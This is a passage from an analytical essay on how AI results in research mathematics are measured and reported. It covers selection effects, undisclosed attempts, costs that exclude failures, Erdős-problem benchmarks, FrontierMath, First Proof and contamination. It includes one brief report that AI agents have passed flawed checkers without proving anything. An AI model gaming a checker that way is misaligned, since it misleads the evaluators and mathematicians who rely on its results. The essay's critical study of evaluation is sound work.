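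This kind of work is near the autonomous end of a scale that Tao drew up in January 2026. At the other end, mathematicians write a difficult paper mostly by traditional means and use AI for code, references or pictures. Tao noticed that the solutions with the most AI involvement tended to be the simplest. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that he attributes this partly to a selection effect. People can cheaply run an automated system over hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a model working alone can solve only simple problems.

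Finally, companies choose which results to publish. OpenAI described its ten results of August 2026 as "a selection". *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem. Brown added that it had not spent much on each one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the unit distance proof came from testing a model on what OpenAI called "a collection of Erdős problems", a phrase that does not specify how many problems were tested.

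Research papers similarly leave out most failures. In Jin and colleagues' survey, the papers that used AI for mathematics named 717 open problems and described 71% of them as fully resolved. Mathematicians seldom write a paper about a problem that a chatbot failed to solve, so the 71% is not a success rate. Tao (2026) made the same point about social media in a January post. A person or company whose tool makes no progress has little reason to say so, and a report of failure is less likely to spread.

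Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. If 300 hobbyists each try one problem and the only one to succeed posts a proof, all 300 have behaved reasonably, but the public sees one success and no failures. (Skeptics who collect only a model's failures create the opposite distortion.)

### The effect of undisclosed attempts

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a system solves each problem with probability p, and the result on one problem doesn't affect the result on another. It fails on a given problem with probability 1 − p, and on all N problems with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

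1 − (1 − p)^N.

A weak system might have p = 1% and a strong one p = 5%. If a company names one problem in advance and its system solves it, the strong system was five times as likely as the weak one to produce that result. A reader who had thought the company equally likely to have either system should now put the chance that it has the strong one at five in six, or about 83%.

Suppose instead that the company tries 300 problems, doesn't disclose the number, and announces that its system has solved an open problem. The weak system has a 95% chance of at least one success, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The strong system's chance of having none is about two in ten million. The announcement is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely with the strong system as with the weak one, and the reader's estimate that the system is strong should rise from 50% to 51%.

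| Problems tried | Chance of a success, weak system | Chance of a success, strong system | Strong-to-weak ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 99.4% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95.1% | Almost 100% | 1.05 |

If the company publishes both the number of problems solved and the number attempted, the evidence becomes very strong. Out of 300 problems, the weak system would solve three on average and the strong one 15. Exactly three successes would favor the weak system by about 1,700 to one, while exactly 15 would favor the strong one by about 240,000 to one.

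Real problems vary in difficulty, so an average success rate is less informative than it looks. A system that always solved three easy problems and never solved the other 297 would also average 1%. Its owner would be certain to have something to announce, but the system would have no chance on the problems mathematicians most wanted solved.

By January 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had begun a public record of what happened when people gave open Erdős problems to leading language models, including the failures. Terence Tao praised the project and concluded from it that the true success rate was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that rate still meant about six to twelve solutions, which Tao considered impressive. The great majority of these were solutions to the easiest problems, and he saw no sign that the models could solve a typical Erdős problem.

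### Repeated tries at one problem

Naming the problem in advance removes one kind of selection but leaves another, because a company can try the same problem many times. The same formula applies, with p as the chance of success on each try and N as the number of tries. Researchers call the result "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. A system with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 tries and a 95% chance within 300. If the company publishes only the try that worked, the system appears to have solved the problem on its first try.

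The formula overstates what repetition can do, since tries at one problem usually aren't independent. If a proof needs an idea that the model is very unlikely to produce, 300 tries may all fail for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved one hard problem in all six attempts and another in one of three, but never solved most of the others. Extra tries therefore help most with problems that a system can already solve some of the time.

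Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognize the right answer. A formal proof checker can easily reject 299 failures. Without one, a mathematician has to read all the plausible-looking proofs, which often takes longer than producing them.

Leaving out failed tries can also make a solution look less expensive than it was. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. At $2,000 per try and a 1% chance of success, a solution costs $200,000 on average, but a company can truthfully say that the successful try cost $2,000.

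Published costs sometimes exclude failed runs. *h1* (2026), a paper about a system that proves theorems in Lean, reports costs "conditional on success", following the practice of Google DeepMind's study of the 353 problems. This is a sensible way to compare how efficiently two systems solve a problem that both can solve. But on Erdős problem 125, which Google DeepMind's agent had solved, all 16 runs of h1 ended in timeout errors, so the paper could give no cost.

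The announcement of the 353-problem study gave a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If every attempt had cost $300, for example, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine statements the agent resolved. That may still be cheap for new mathematics, but it is about 40 times the per-problem figure a reader would remember.

### The Erdős problems as a benchmark

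Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered from about $10 to several thousand dollars for solutions to some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems in early 2023, mainly for personal use, and put them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open. Quanta Magazine reports that AI companies saw in early 2026 that the list could serve as a benchmark. It was public and large, and it concentrated on number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models had done best.

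Bloom, whose website hosts the list, has criticized its use as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people had already put into them. Mathematicians had forgotten many of the problems AI solved until the website made them popular again, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Earlier effort is the easiest of these to overlook. "Open for 50 years" may mean that experts failed for 50 years, or that hardly anyone tried. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before most of the AI activity, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved. Many of them apparently needed little more than someone's attention, and in some cases someone had only found or checked an older proof.

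On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto announced that a language model had solved Erdős problem 333 on its own, and believed it was the first time a model had done this for an Erdős problem that people had not already solved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Problem 397, which also had an AI solution, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for its olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

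Barreto and Price solved problem 728 in January 2026, and this time nobody found an earlier proof. The same notes describe it as a minor problem solved with known methods. Scientific American reported in early 2026 that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to solved since October, mostly by finding existing solutions. Such searches are useful to mathematicians, but they test a different ability from proving new theorems.

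Among the AI successes, Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for the unit distance conjecture (problem 90) and problems 146 and 183, the last two from OpenAI's August release. They call the solution of these problems by AI a "watershed moment". All three were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers. A simple count of solved Erdős problems would give the unit distance conjecture the same weight as problem 728.

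### Google DeepMind's survey of 700 problems

Google DeepMind published unusually complete numbers for an early attempt at the problems on Bloom's list. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemini-based system 700 problems that the site listed as open. A language model filtered the system's solutions, and human experts then judged those that remained, first for correctness and then for novelty.

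| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions left after the automatic check | 212 |
| Candidates that people graded | 200 |
| Flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 |
| Already in the literature | 9 |
| New | 4, including 2 partial solutions |

More than two-thirds of the graded candidates were wrong despite passing the automatic check. Another 50 were technically correct but missed the point, typically because they answered the problem as worded rather than the question Erdős had in mind. Erdős sometimes stated problems loosely, and a loose statement can have a trivial answer.

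A company could describe these results in several ways without saying anything false. It could report that 63 of 200 graded proofs were correct (31.5%), that its system had addressed 13 of 700 problems (1.9%), or that it had found new solutions to four of 700 (0.6%). It could also announce only the two complete new solutions. Feng and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the numbers that make this comparison possible.

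*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that even 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proving theorems. The 13 combine new proofs with old ones found in the literature. The 700 come from the website's labels, which nobody had independently checked, and at least nine of those problems weren't open. The number of new solutions also depends on how thoroughly people search for earlier ones. Feng and colleagues first counted their solution to problem 935 as new, then reclassified it as a rediscovery. Their abstract still gives five new solutions, while the full text gives four. They concluded that the problems they addressed had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

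These numbers describe a system from the beginning of 2026, and later systems did much better. OpenAI's October release covered about 9% of the problems its model had tried, or about 6% counting only those OpenAI described as fully solved. The two studies used different lists of problems, so they don't show exactly how much the models improved. Leech and colleagues contrast the October rate with a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A harder list would lower the rate even if the model had not got worse.

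### Problems that were already famous

Selection explains much less about the most famous successes. The list of seven Millennium Prize Problems dates from 2000, long before the current models existed, so no company chose them because its model had found them easy. The mathematician Grigori Perelman solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, a few years later. With only six left, a company cannot quietly try hundreds and announce only the one its model solved.

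By the end of November 2026 AI had solved two of the six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. A rough calculation can treat the companies' models as one system that attempts each problem once. With a 1% chance on each, the system would solve two or more about once in 700 times. With a 5% chance, it would do so about once in 30 times, which makes the result roughly 22 times as likely. Since the result would be surprising even at 5%, the best models' true chance on such problems is probably well above that, at least with the resources that the companies used.

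The companies may have made many unreported attempts at each problem. But more attempts help a weak system only if its chance of success on each one isn't tiny, and generations of experts had worked on these problems without success. A system with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have a 0.03% chance of succeeding in 300 attempts. With 10,000 independent attempts, one for each agent in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group, its chance would still be only 1%. It would need about three million attempts for a 95% chance.

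The same argument applies, less strongly, to the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's model also tried other Erdős problems, which may explain why the company announced this one, but doesn't explain how the model solved a well-known question from 1946. Later successes were not limited to obscure problems either. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of the top 500 open problems in an AI-made ranking by importance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 difficult Erdős problems Bloom had picked as a test in August had solutions by October 29.

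Fame is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to existing methods. OpenAI was also somewhat selective among the Millennium problems, and ended up concentrating on the one that looked most promising.

Cost and human help also matter as much here as for obscure problems. If one success took millions of dollars of computing and another took months of expert guidance, a mathematician with a $300 budget can't use them to estimate how often a model would solve a problem of their own.

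## Tests that fix the list of problems in advance

If researchers choose the problems before they run a model and then report every result, they can measure how often it fails. Several groups built such tests in 2026, mostly from open problems. Solve rates on these tests range from zero to 90%, depending on the model, the budget and how the testers picked the problems.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Bloom built from 68 hard Erdős conjectures, shows what such a test must set in advance. Every problem on the list counts toward the score, whether or not a model solves it. The fixed budget prevents unreported extra attempts, which can make a weak system look strong. Running several models on the list shows whether an older or rival model could have solved the same problems. The models also work alone in a published harness, so no mathematician can steer them toward a proof.

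These rules don't prevent contamination, but using open problems does until someone publishes a solution. Testers can then drop the solved problem and compare all models on the rest, though the list will be shorter and probably harder.

Open problems have no answer key, so testers have used computer programs, formal proofs and expert referees to mark the answers. The choice of method determines which parts of mathematics a test can include.

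### Programs that check an object

Some mathematical objects are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half the positions. Nobody had found one with 668 rows until August 2026, when an Anthropic researcher reported one and credited three people and Claude. A computer can check the grid almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

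*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems whose answers a program can check. Most ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately, such as one that comes from an integral and is about 1.77425. The model sees at most five significant figures of the number, and the program compares the value of the model's formula with the true value to as many as 20 digits. Other problems ask for an improvement on the best published result, such as a denser packing. The rest ask for an object that nobody has found, and the program tests whether the answer has the required properties.

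A match to 20 digits is strong evidence but not a proof. For example, e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about 30 digits but isn't a whole number. Wang and colleagues therefore treat matching formulas as high-confidence conjectures. They also use another language model to screen out answers that simply calculate the number and present it as a formula, so screening mistakes can affect the score.

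Most leading models scored below 10% on HorizonMath. Even those scores slightly overstate how much new mathematics the models produced, because the list includes some solved problems for calibration. But GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each found three new results.

FrontierMath Open Problems, from the research organization Epoch AI, has a separate checking program for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four runs per problem, each limited to one million output tokens, and a mathematician confirms any solution before it enters the main chart. HorizonMath's checkers are public, but Epoch AI keeps its own private and sells access to them. So far only OpenAI has bought access.

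A grading program can check whether a proposed mathematical object works, but it cannot accept a proof that no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom report an estimate that 10–40% of the problems in FrontierMath Open Problems are unsolvable in the required form. A perfect system might therefore score only 60%, and nobody knows the true maximum score.

The list has also changed since the test began. According to the change log on the *FrontierMath* page for the open problems, Epoch AI expanded the test to 50 problems in July 2026 and removed two whose checkers could miss correct solutions. It later removed another because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough.

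That last removal is awkward because the hypergraph problem was the first on the list that AI had solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had worked through batches of Erdős problems with GPT-5.2. The mathematician who contributed the problem had tried to solve it several times and had rated it "moderately interesting". Epoch AI's later judgment may well be right, but unsolved problems are less likely to be reviewed again, so removals of this kind tend to lower the AI score.

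Deciding who solved a problem can be just as difficult. In August 2026 Epoch AI credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, because the solvers could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and relabeled several problems. It suggested counting problems with that label as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. The number of AI solutions on a chart could therefore rise without any new mathematics.

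The main limitation of checking programs is that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can check. AI agents have also passed flawed checkers without proving anything.

### Formal proofs

A test that requires formal proofs can include general statements. The testers write each conjecture in Lean, and the model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. The only exception would be a statement that no one can prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions.

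FrontierMath Erdős checks every submission with Comparator, a program from the organization that develops Lean. Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it reruns the proof from scratch on a clean machine. Because it works for every problem, testers don't have to write 68 separate checkers, any of which could be faulty.

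Translating a proof into Lean can be much harder than writing it in English. Epoch AI cites the unit distance proof, which was 18 pages long. The Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model could find a correct proof, reach its spending limit while translating it, and receive the same score as a model that could not begin to solve the problem. Fields whose basic definitions are missing from the library are hard to test at all.

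The formal statement can also differ from what the mathematician meant. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom reviewed each of them, but Epoch AI still warned that they might contain errors and looked for more experts to check them.

For some problems, a correct proof wouldn't settle whether the model had succeeded. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) introduced qtBench, a set of 29 open problems that each require a simple rule explaining the coefficients of certain polynomials. An arbitrary rule can give the right coefficients without explaining them. Lean could verify that the numbers match, but a mathematician has to judge whether the rule is natural. A program therefore checks the answers first, followed by a language model and then an expert.

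GPT-6 Astra had two hours per problem and produced nothing that passed both automatic stages. OpenAI's internal models, running in the company's own harness, returned proposals for 21 problems, and Cainelli and colleagues considered ten of them genuine. The public model's score was therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI could already do. It isn't clear how much of the difference came from better models and how much from larger budgets, because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the internal runs.

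### Human referees and AI judges

Human referees can grade an ordinary written proof in any field. They can also tell a small gap from a hopeless strategy, which a proof assistant such as Lean cannot do. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that a journal editor implicitly asks a referee five questions, including whether the proof is correct and whether the writing is adequate. A proof assistant can be used to answer only the question about correctness and part of one other.

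Referees are least reliable at judging whether a proof is correct, which is what Lean checks best. They can easily miss an error in a long proof, and two experts may disagree about how serious a gap is. They also have to grade a new set of proofs for every new model, while a computer can rerun a Lean check at almost no cost. This is why tests with human referees have only about ten problems.

AI judges are cheaper, but they can disagree widely. In *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), seven AI systems attempted 82 open problems in mathematics and physics, and four language models judged every answer. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average solve rate of 14.0%. But one judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted 15 of Astra's answers (18.3%), while two others accepted only nine (11.0%).

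The judges may also favor certain models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both OpenAI models higher scores, and all five Chinese models lower scores, than any other judge did. This could be bias, or GPT-5.6 Sol may have been the better judge. Li and colleagues had no reference solutions that could settle the question, so the 14.0% is best read as an estimate of how convincing the answers were to other language models.

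### FrontierMath Erdős

Thomas Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

Another mathematician would have made a different list, as Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers where no two pairs have the same sum, so one new insight could conceivably solve several of them. Three of the 68 conjectures come from the single problem of how many colors the plane needs if points exactly one unit apart must have different colors. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the test has a conjecture for each, so a proof that the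 answer is 7 would settle all three.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models could use Lean, a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

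One of the two solutions was a proof for problem 126, which concerns how many prime numbers divide at least one of the sums when n different positive whole numbers are added in pairs. Paul Erdős and Paul Turán had shown in 1934 that this count must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, which is very slow. Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved, for $247, that it must grow at least as fast as the square root of n. Its other solution, which cost $218, disproved problem 74, a conjecture about infinite networks.

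Two solutions alone are too few to rank the models. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and each solution were equally likely to come from either, both would come from Astra about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts give better evidence. Astra solved both problems on every attempt, so its success probably wasn't just luck.

### Two, three or five out of 68

Astra actually solved three conjectures during the official run. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices yet, so the harness calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts stopped at the $300 limit had in fact cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and counted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

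Problem 1 is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Repeated doubling produces such sets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the numbers grow quickly. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that it can be smaller than any fixed fraction of 2^n if n is large enough.

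A budget that is extended whenever a model finds something interesting is no longer fixed, so such a result is left out, even though $105 may seem a perverse reason to exclude it. The correction also cannot undo the effect that the wrong prices may have had on Astra's work. When Astra had spent $300 at the real prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, so it was pacing itself for a longer attempt and might have worked differently with accurate information.

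Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, often with larger budgets. These attempts produced solutions to problems 548 and 571, bringing the total to five.

| What counts | Solved by GPT-6 Astra | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Official run, at most $300 per attempt | 2 | 2.9% |
| Official run, including the $405 solution | 3 | 4.4% |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 | 7.4% |

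All three figures are accurate, and the largest is two and a half times the smallest. Only the 2.9% can be compared with the other four models' scores of zero, because Epoch AI didn't give those models the extra attempts.

The costs vary even more. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Most of that money went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures that solved none of them. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost only $1,586 in total, so a company that published just those attempts could have announced five important results for about $320 each.

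By the end of October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release that month. Epoch AI keeps these outside results separate from the benchmark scores. Bloom had fixed the list before the release, so OpenAI couldn't choose which problems would count. But the list was public by September 1, so OpenAI could have targeted those problems, and its model wasn't subject to the $300 limit. The jump from two to 17 suggests rapid progress, but it doesn't show how many of the 68 the newer model would solve under the official rules.

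### OEIS Open and AlphaProof Nexus

A similar test with less famous problems gave much higher scores. The test began with AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system that settled nine of 353 formal Erdős statements in May 2026. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, also tested the system on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalog of number patterns. It proved or disproved 44 (9%).

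AlphaProof Nexus works on many incomplete proofs at once, each a Lean file with placeholders for the missing steps. Copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite these drafts using Lean's error messages. They can also send a missing step to AlphaProof, a specialized program that searches for chains of Lean steps. A smaller Gemini model ranks the drafts by plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system tends to develop the higher-ranked ones further. It stops when a draft has no gaps and passes the final check.

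Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 conjectures to ordinary language models in a much simpler harness, with little more than Lean, a command line, a text editor and some standard mathematics software. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. The average cost of a solved conjecture was between $6 and $10, while the AlphaProof Nexus team estimated about $10 for its own system.

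This doesn't mean that AlphaProof Nexus had a bad harness, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro and models were improving quickly. But there is some evidence that elaborate harnesses added little on these problems. Adamczewski also tried a more complex agent and, separately, gave the models a large library of papers, but neither change raised the scores.

Larger budgets helped. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a budget of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%. Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much added roughly ten percentage points. At that rate, raising the budget from $50 to $200 would add only about six points, so the rest of the increase from 30% to 44% presumably came from newer models and from chance. A score on 100 problems can easily be off by five points.

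Some of the solved conjectures may also have been easier than their authors intended, because Gemini translated them all into Lean and may have introduced errors. People had reviewed the 44 that AlphaProof Nexus solved and found no translation errors, but Adamczewski didn't check the others. When Comparator rechecked Opus 4.8's solutions, the model's score fell from 147 to 144. It lost five solutions because their Lean statements had an unusual defect, and gained two because proofs that the earlier checker had rejected were valid. A person might find more subtle errors, but they would have to be very common to explain the difference between this test and FrontierMath Erdős.

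### Why the same model scores 44% and 0%

Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of 100 OEIS conjectures at $200 each, but none of Bloom's 68 conjectures at $300 each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43% of the OEIS conjectures and none of Bloom's. Both tests used Lean and similar tools, and both let a model either prove or disprove each statement, so most of the gap must come from the problems.

The two groups picked their problems in nearly opposite ways. Google DeepMind started with 2,649 OEIS conjectures and asked Gemini to choose 500 that were nontrivial, interesting, "not famous open problems" and "good candidates for automated theorem-proving". Eight of the 500 were excluded for technical reasons. Bloom looked for the problems that seemed hardest and most important, many of which experts had studied for decades.

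The OEIS conjectures have probably had little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's catalog entry lists no links or references, and a single mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37%. They also mostly concern whole numbers and simple operations, which are easy to express in Lean. The score of 44% therefore comes from neglected questions that suit the software, while the score of zero comes from famous questions that many experts have failed to answer. Most research problems fall somewhere between these two groups.

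*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on a random sample of 200 conjectures from recently posted mathematics papers, one from each paper. The models worked in turn, and each later model received only the conjectures still unsolved, along with the previous attempt. They proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering about 60% of the sample. An attempt typically cost under $2.

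That figure probably overstates the model's success by a lot. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposal and passed 84% of them, which would leave just over half the sample. Jenne and colleagues did not have experts check the mathematics. Some of the counterexamples also relied on a condition missing from the conjecture. One was a network with a single point, which the conjecture's authors had almost certainly not meant to include. Finding such gaps helps them correct the statement, but it is much easier than answering the question they meant to ask.

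### First Proof's second batch

First Proof's problems already have unpublished solutions, so the organizers know that each one can be solved and roughly how hard it is. In the first batch, entrants ran their own models and nobody formally graded the results. For the second batch, in the spring of 2026, the organizers ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with ten problems, a 24-hour limit and no human help.

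The problems came from mathematicians' own research and covered fields from geometry to probability. Each had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors could show their problems to AI systems only in a controlled setting where the companies would not retain the data. They also wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how difficult they thought the problem was. One contributor said that a good graduate student who knew his earlier work could solve his problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

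The four systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself and three harnesses built by academic teams at UCLA, at Princeton, and at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. They produced 39 of the 40 possible solutions, with one missing because of a technical problem. About 30 expert referees graded the solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The organizers gave the systems animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees would not know which system had written each solution.

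The referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. To decide between minor and major revisions, a referee asked whether a competent mathematician could fix the error so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. A correct, comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly written. A solution could therefore pass even if it didn't credit the work it borrowed from.

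Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Two more had a solution that needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, in metric geometry. The total of seven combines the results of four systems, so it doesn't show how well any one of them performs. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credited the best system with six or seven correct answers.

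Before the test, the contributors gave their problems to versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The organizers then dropped two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result and the other because a model found a reference that made it easy. None of the models solved any of the final ten. The scores therefore apply to problems that leading models couldn't solve quickly, and would probably have been somewhat higher without this screening. The page limit, by contrast, tends to raise scores, since many research problems need much longer proofs.

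Anthropic and OpenAI helped pay for First Proof, which had asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering. Abouzaid and colleagues write that the money went toward creating the problems and grading the solutions, and that none of it paid the editorial board or the directors. The contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026. Because the grading was anonymous and the referee reports were published, a donor would have had little chance to influence the scores. The project may still find it hard to set rules that its main donors dislike.

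### The third batch

The third batch, held in October 2026, had ten new problems. First Proof (2026) announced the results on October 14 in *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark*. The problems could now have solutions of up to 12 pages, and wrong answers lost points. Referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The table combines the list of systems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores that *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) takes from the official report.

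| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Siege submitted answers to only five problems and got three of them right. It received zero for the five it left out, whereas a wrong answer received a negative score. For a mathematician who has to check every proof, a system that gives up when it is likely to be wrong may be more useful than its rank suggests.

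The results also show how much a harness can help or hurt. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's. MerLean could call Astra too, but it solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone.

Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Every solution it submitted contained major errors, and the run cost about $2,000. The reviewers thought it was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models trail the leading models in research mathematics by much more than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks in May. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one open-weight model in one harness.

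ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch, at a lower cost. The models had improved, but the problems, page limit and scoring rules had also changed, and a gain of two on a ten-problem test could simply reflect an easier set. First Proof plans its next batch for January 2027. One system has already scored nine out of ten, so that batch will probably need harder problems to tell the leading systems apart.

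## Exams with known answers: leaks, company access and worn-out tests

Most published scores still come from exams with known answers. Those answers can reach a model in several ways, and even an exam whose answers stay secret eventually stops being useful for comparing the leading models.

### How an exam wears out

Scores on a new exam usually start very low, and sometimes the way its makers chose the questions guarantees this. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam picked five models and kept only questions that all five got wrong. Suppose a single model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. It would get about 500 wrong, and it would score zero on an exam made up of those 500. On a second attempt, it would get about half of them right without having improved. Some of the early progress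 on such an exam can therefore be due to chance.

Next, companies start to report their scores and compete over them. The questions leak into training data, and developers also train models on similar problems, which is legitimate but makes the exam questions less novel. Scores bunch together near the top, and someone publishes a harder exam. In mathematics, the exams moved from grade-school word problems to competition problems, and then to research-level ones.

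Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute benchmark saturation both to more competent models and to the likely presence of test data in training. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

### Three ways to detect contamination

Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. Contamination ranges from reproducing a solution the model has seen to recombining published techniques, which Adamczewski and Bloom accept can be legitimate research. The tests below mostly detect reproduced solutions.

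The most direct way to check whether a model has already seen a test's questions is to write new ones of the same kind and see whether its score falls, as happened when researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. OpenAI took a similar approach in computer security with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had already been exposed to the older flaws, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous three months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, gives the scores on both tests.

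| Model | Original ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% | 61.0 |

The newer model kept 39% of its original score, while the older one kept 7%. But the recent flaws may be harder to exploit, and the two tests may count success differently, so contamination could explain anything from most of the drop to very little of it. Results from two models on one hacking test also can't show whether the drop is shrinking in mathematics.

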